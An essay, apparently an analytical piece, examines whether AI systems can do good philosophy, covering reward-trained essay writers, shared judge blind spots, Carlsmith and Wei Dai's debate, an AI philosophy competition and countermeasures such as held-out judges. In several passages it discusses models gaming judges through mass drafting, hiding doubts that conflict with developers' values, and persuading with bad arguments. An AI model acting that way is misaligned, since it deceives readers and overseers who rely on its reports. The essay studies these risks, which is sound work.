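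So far, AI-written papers have shown little skill at answering objections in advance. Those that editors have noticed are mostly bad, and the DeepMind model made fewer concessions as training went on. But these are early systems, and training should make them better at answering a known judge's objections.

Goldman gave up his causal theory of knowledge because of a counterexample that he published himself. A model rewarded for a finished essay defending a thesis gets nothing for reporting that the thesis is hopeless, so it will probably seldom abandon one. If a system writes 10,000 drafts and keeps one, it discards the others because they scored badly, which isn't the same as finding out that they were wrong. Researchers could test the prediction by giving models theses with a known fatal flaw and counting how often the models withdraw them at each stage of training.

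### Why AI might do worse than philosophers

AI systems can make far more attempts per judge than people can, and the judges may share blind spots. Suppose a draft must satisfy three judges, and each judge wrongly approves one worthless draft in a thousand. If their mistakes are independent, only one worthless draft in a billion will get past all three, and a search through 10,000 drafts will almost certainly not find one. If the three judges are versions of the same model, they may all make the same mistakes, in which case the extra two add nothing. Human referees also share some prejudices, but their mistakes are probably more independent because they had different teachers.

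Philosophers also have interests that a referee can't change. Gettier kept working through puzzles for decades without publishing them, and Nguyen noticed that the papers he was writing to advance his career bored him. A model may have something like curiosity, but training can alter it along with everything else. The model would then have no independent motive to resist the reward.

Training that has nothing to do with philosophy could also impair a model's philosophical reasoning. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* suggests that a model may learn to suppress any philosophical reasoning that casts doubt on the values its developers want. It may instead keep the doubts and hide them. Cooper and colleagues similarly worried that safety training could make models worse at questioning widely accepted ideas, but their results didn't support this.

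Models also pick up habits from human writing. If the critics are right about philosophy journals, a model trained on those journals may have learned to write narrow papers before anyone rewards it for them. This could explain why Strohmaier already sees technical, minor points. It would also make the effect of a reward harder to measure, so the predictions compare models before and after they are trained with the reward.

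### Why AI might do better

A profession changes its standards slowly, partly because people hired under the old ones go on to referee and hire. A developer who finds that a reward favours long-winded papers can change the reward and retrain the model. A journal editor may struggle to find even two referees, but a developer can use several judges with different tastes and keep some of them out of training to check whether the improvement is real.

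AI systems can also read much more than any philosopher. Strohmaier argues that this matters especially in philosophy because its problems depend on one another. A question in metaphysics may depend on a theory of meaning or a result in physics, and few people know all the relevant literature. AI agents could search it, formalize published theories and use software to look for counterexamples. He expects philosophy to become "capital-intensive", with better results for those who spend more on computing.

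Whether more computing leads to better results depends on how the results can be checked. In formal epistemology, software can confirm that a case breaks a theory's stated rules. To test a definition of causation, a system could go through all 3,984 patterns of four causes instead of the fifty or so famous diagrams, but somebody would still have to judge what caused what in each one. Without trustworthy judgments, AI could repeat the Gettier literature on a much larger scale, producing a new definition and its refutation every few seconds. Strohmaier's partial answer is that even where firm conclusions aren't available, AI can map thousands of combinations of views and work out which ones fit together. That would be useful even to people who never agree on which combination is true.

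AI systems don't need tenure either. A philosopher who concludes that her specialty is chmess has a strong reason to keep quiet, but a model loses nothing by saying so unless its training penalizes such answers. The companies that train models could lose business, though, since customers may prefer a confident answer to being told that their question has no answer.

### Carlsmith and Wei Dai

Two writers who think AI needs to be good at philosophy disagree about how well people can ensure that it is. One of them, Joe Carlsmith, works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. His *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026) treats philosophy largely as extending our concepts to unfamiliar cases, as philosophers did when they asked whether Smith has knowledge in Gettier's examples. His most worrying example is manipulation. A very capable AI will be able to influence people in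 ways nobody has thought of, including some that people can't understand, and it will have to decide which of them count as manipulation.

Carlsmith expects advanced systems to be able to do philosophy in ways we would endorse, but he thinks getting them to do it that way will be harder. He grants that philosophy may be unusually hard to evaluate, because events don't test ethical claims the way they test forecasts, and consensus among philosophers doesn't guarantee truth. He is still fairly hopeful, partly because he thinks we survive most philosophical mistakes. He lists several kinds of work that could start now, such as studying how models' philosophical reasoning carries over to new cases and using AI to help people evaluate arguments they couldn't assess alone. He would also train models more on first-rate examples of people applying a concept to a new situation in practice than on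 the theoretical arguments in most academic papers. That might keep models from picking up the profession's habits.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, is much less hopeful. Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compared AI doing philosophy with early image models generating deformed hands. Developers could expect to fix the hands because anyone can spot a sixth finger, photographs of hands are easy to take, and we understand how hands work. He thinks philosophy has none of these advantages. AI-generated hands later improved a lot, which fits his explanation.

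A commenter objected that the existing literature and human evaluation might be enough, and that people wouldn't hand power to a system they could see was bad at philosophy. Dai replied that he was uncertain about much of this, but feared that systems optimized to persuade would win people over with bad arguments. Discussing the same essay on another forum, he added that hardly anyone trusts today's AI with philosophy, but many people might trust a system that only seemed to have improved.

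In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Dai argued that human evaluations don't seem safe against a system that optimizes at a superhuman level, and he found the results of AI-assisted evaluation underwhelming so far. The blind-spot example supports his first point, since a judge who is fine for ordinary authors can fail completely against a large enough search. Cooper and colleagues' results support Carlsmith on a narrower point, that careful experts can agree about arguments at roughly the level people write now. We can't tell from either result what will happen when the arguments are better than the experts' own.

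Bentham's Bulldog suggests that in that situation, philosophers could grade AI systems slightly better than themselves, and those systems could grade the next generation, because we can often recognize better philosophy than we can write. In an interview for Forethought, a research organization, Fin Moorhouse doubted that this kind of self-evaluation would work well enough. The interview also covered the risk that rejecting whatever looks weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. Levy expects a milder version of this problem when journal referees judge surprising papers. Under Bentham's Bulldog's proposal, each generation of judges would pass this problem on to the next.

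### Whether it matters who wrote an argument

If AI becomes good at producing the usual signs of quality, readers will have to rely on something else. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, quoted in Daily Nous, suggests authorship. He says an expert's choice to write something is evidence that it deserves attention, because experts' word choices reflect sensitivities they may not know they have. He therefore thinks journals should reject AI-written papers. He adds that an expert who checks an AI's draft is in a worse position than one who writes her own, since she can easily accept a phrase she would never have chosen. This is also a problem for anyone relying on human supervision to catch a model's mistakes.

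The philosopher Dale Miller replied that publication in a journal like *Ethics* is such strong evidence of a paper's quality that it hardly matters whether a human wrote it. Another commenter answered that papers vary a great deal even in top journals, and that the author has usually thought about the subject far more than the referees have. BMJ's *Why journal editors should stop policing authorship* (2026) supports Miller's view, arguing that journals exist to certify that a manuscript is competent and original, and that editors should stop investigating how authors produced it.

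Miller's reply is convincing as long as referees remain good at telling strong papers from weak ones. If AI systems learn to satisfy referees without improving their arguments, a journal's approval will be a less reliable sign of quality, and Schwitzgebel's evidence will matter more. But authorship is a proxy too, and it is easy to fake because anyone can put a human name on an AI's paper.

### The AI Philosophy Competition

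A competition now under way will provide some evidence. Zachary Goodsell and Elliott Thornley invited people to submit up to three essays on any philosophical topic by 31 October 2026. AI had to write most of each essay, with some guidance allowed, and entrants had to explain their methods in a report. The judges include David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves, Easwaran and Daniel Greco. Easwaran and Greco have both seen weak papers that they suspected AI had written. The top three essays will win $3,000, $2,000 and $1,000, with another $5,000 for creative methods. The organizers plan to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

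The judging can show whether leading philosophers think the best of these essays are any good. If they admire several, it will be hard to argue that AI can only produce empty papers. The reports may also show whether the winners found general ways to improve how well models do philosophy or just worked around weaknesses that AI companies will soon fix.

It will be harder to tell how much credit belongs to the AI, because an entrant may have chosen one essay from hundreds. The judges also know the essays are AI-written and have no human essays to compare them with. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, describes a study that suggests knowing a work is AI-written can affect how people judge it. In interviews over three years, sixteen philosophy scholars grew more convinced that AI doesn't do genuine philosophy. But when they rated anonymous answers, they credited the AI's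 with originality. The study was small and doesn't show which of their judgments was right.

A prize from eminent philosophers is itself expert approval, so it can't show whether experts approve of work that makes progress. The essays could still help test the predictions. Because entrants chose their own topics, researchers could count how many of the highest-rated essays repair a recent claim, then see how critics from outside the panel judge those essays.

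### Countermeasures

The best defence against a model that has learned one judge's quirks is to test it with other judges that developers keep out of training. If the training judge's scores rise and the others' don't, the developers should stop training. The DeepMind experiment had no separate judge. But separate judges help only if they differ in the relevant ways, and philosophers disagree even about what a panel should include. One commenter on Dai's essay imagined two AI answers to the same question about truth, one in the style of Jacques Derrida and one in the style of analytic philosophy, and thought that each camp would dismiss the other's answer as bad philosophy. A panel drawn from one tradition would miss that tradition's shared mistakes, while a very mixed panel might agree on almost nothing.

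Researchers can test whether a judge detects mistakes by planting some. They know the planted claims are wrong, so they have some ground truth to check the judge against. For example, they could take a good critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, change it to blame the wrong premise, and see whether the score falls. This test would have exposed Claude Opus 4's mistake. It could also reveal a judge that accepts false premises, as the DeepMind judge may have done. But researchers can only plant errors they already understand, and a judge that passes every such test could still reward trivial papers.

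To guard against triviality, developers could use an outsider test like Dennett's. Before rewarding a line of argument, they would ask people outside philosophy whether they can see why the question matters. This should catch the worst cases of chmess. But the test would make a bad reward, because a model trained to make outsiders care would be learning to persuade, which is what Dai fears. It would be safer to run the test occasionally and leave its results out of training.

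Another way to get outside the profession is to use philosophy in real decisions. Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building Pensatura, an AI system meant to provide "philosophy on demand". They had argued earlier, in *Philosophers Ought to Develop, Theorize About, and Use Philosophically Relevant AI*, that AI could change philosophy as much as writing did. *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay 2026) gives the example of an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own tests. The prototype records each argument's premises, a claim about how they support the conclusion, and the objections to that claim. It uses Lean to check arguments that someone has formalized. The prototype already processes about 2 billion tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a day, and Clay expects hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027.

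Pensatura's design should help with some of the problems. People who have to make a decision are unlikely to pay for the sixth reply in a series, and a permanent record of premises makes it easier to find the one that failed. But the outcome of a decision is a poor test of whether the philosophy was right. If the company gives its research system a lot of authority and nothing goes wrong for a year, the argument may have been good or the company may have been lucky. Decision-makers may also prefer a system that tells them what they wanted to hear, and their satisfaction would then be one more proxy for progress. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would count as success for a system like this.
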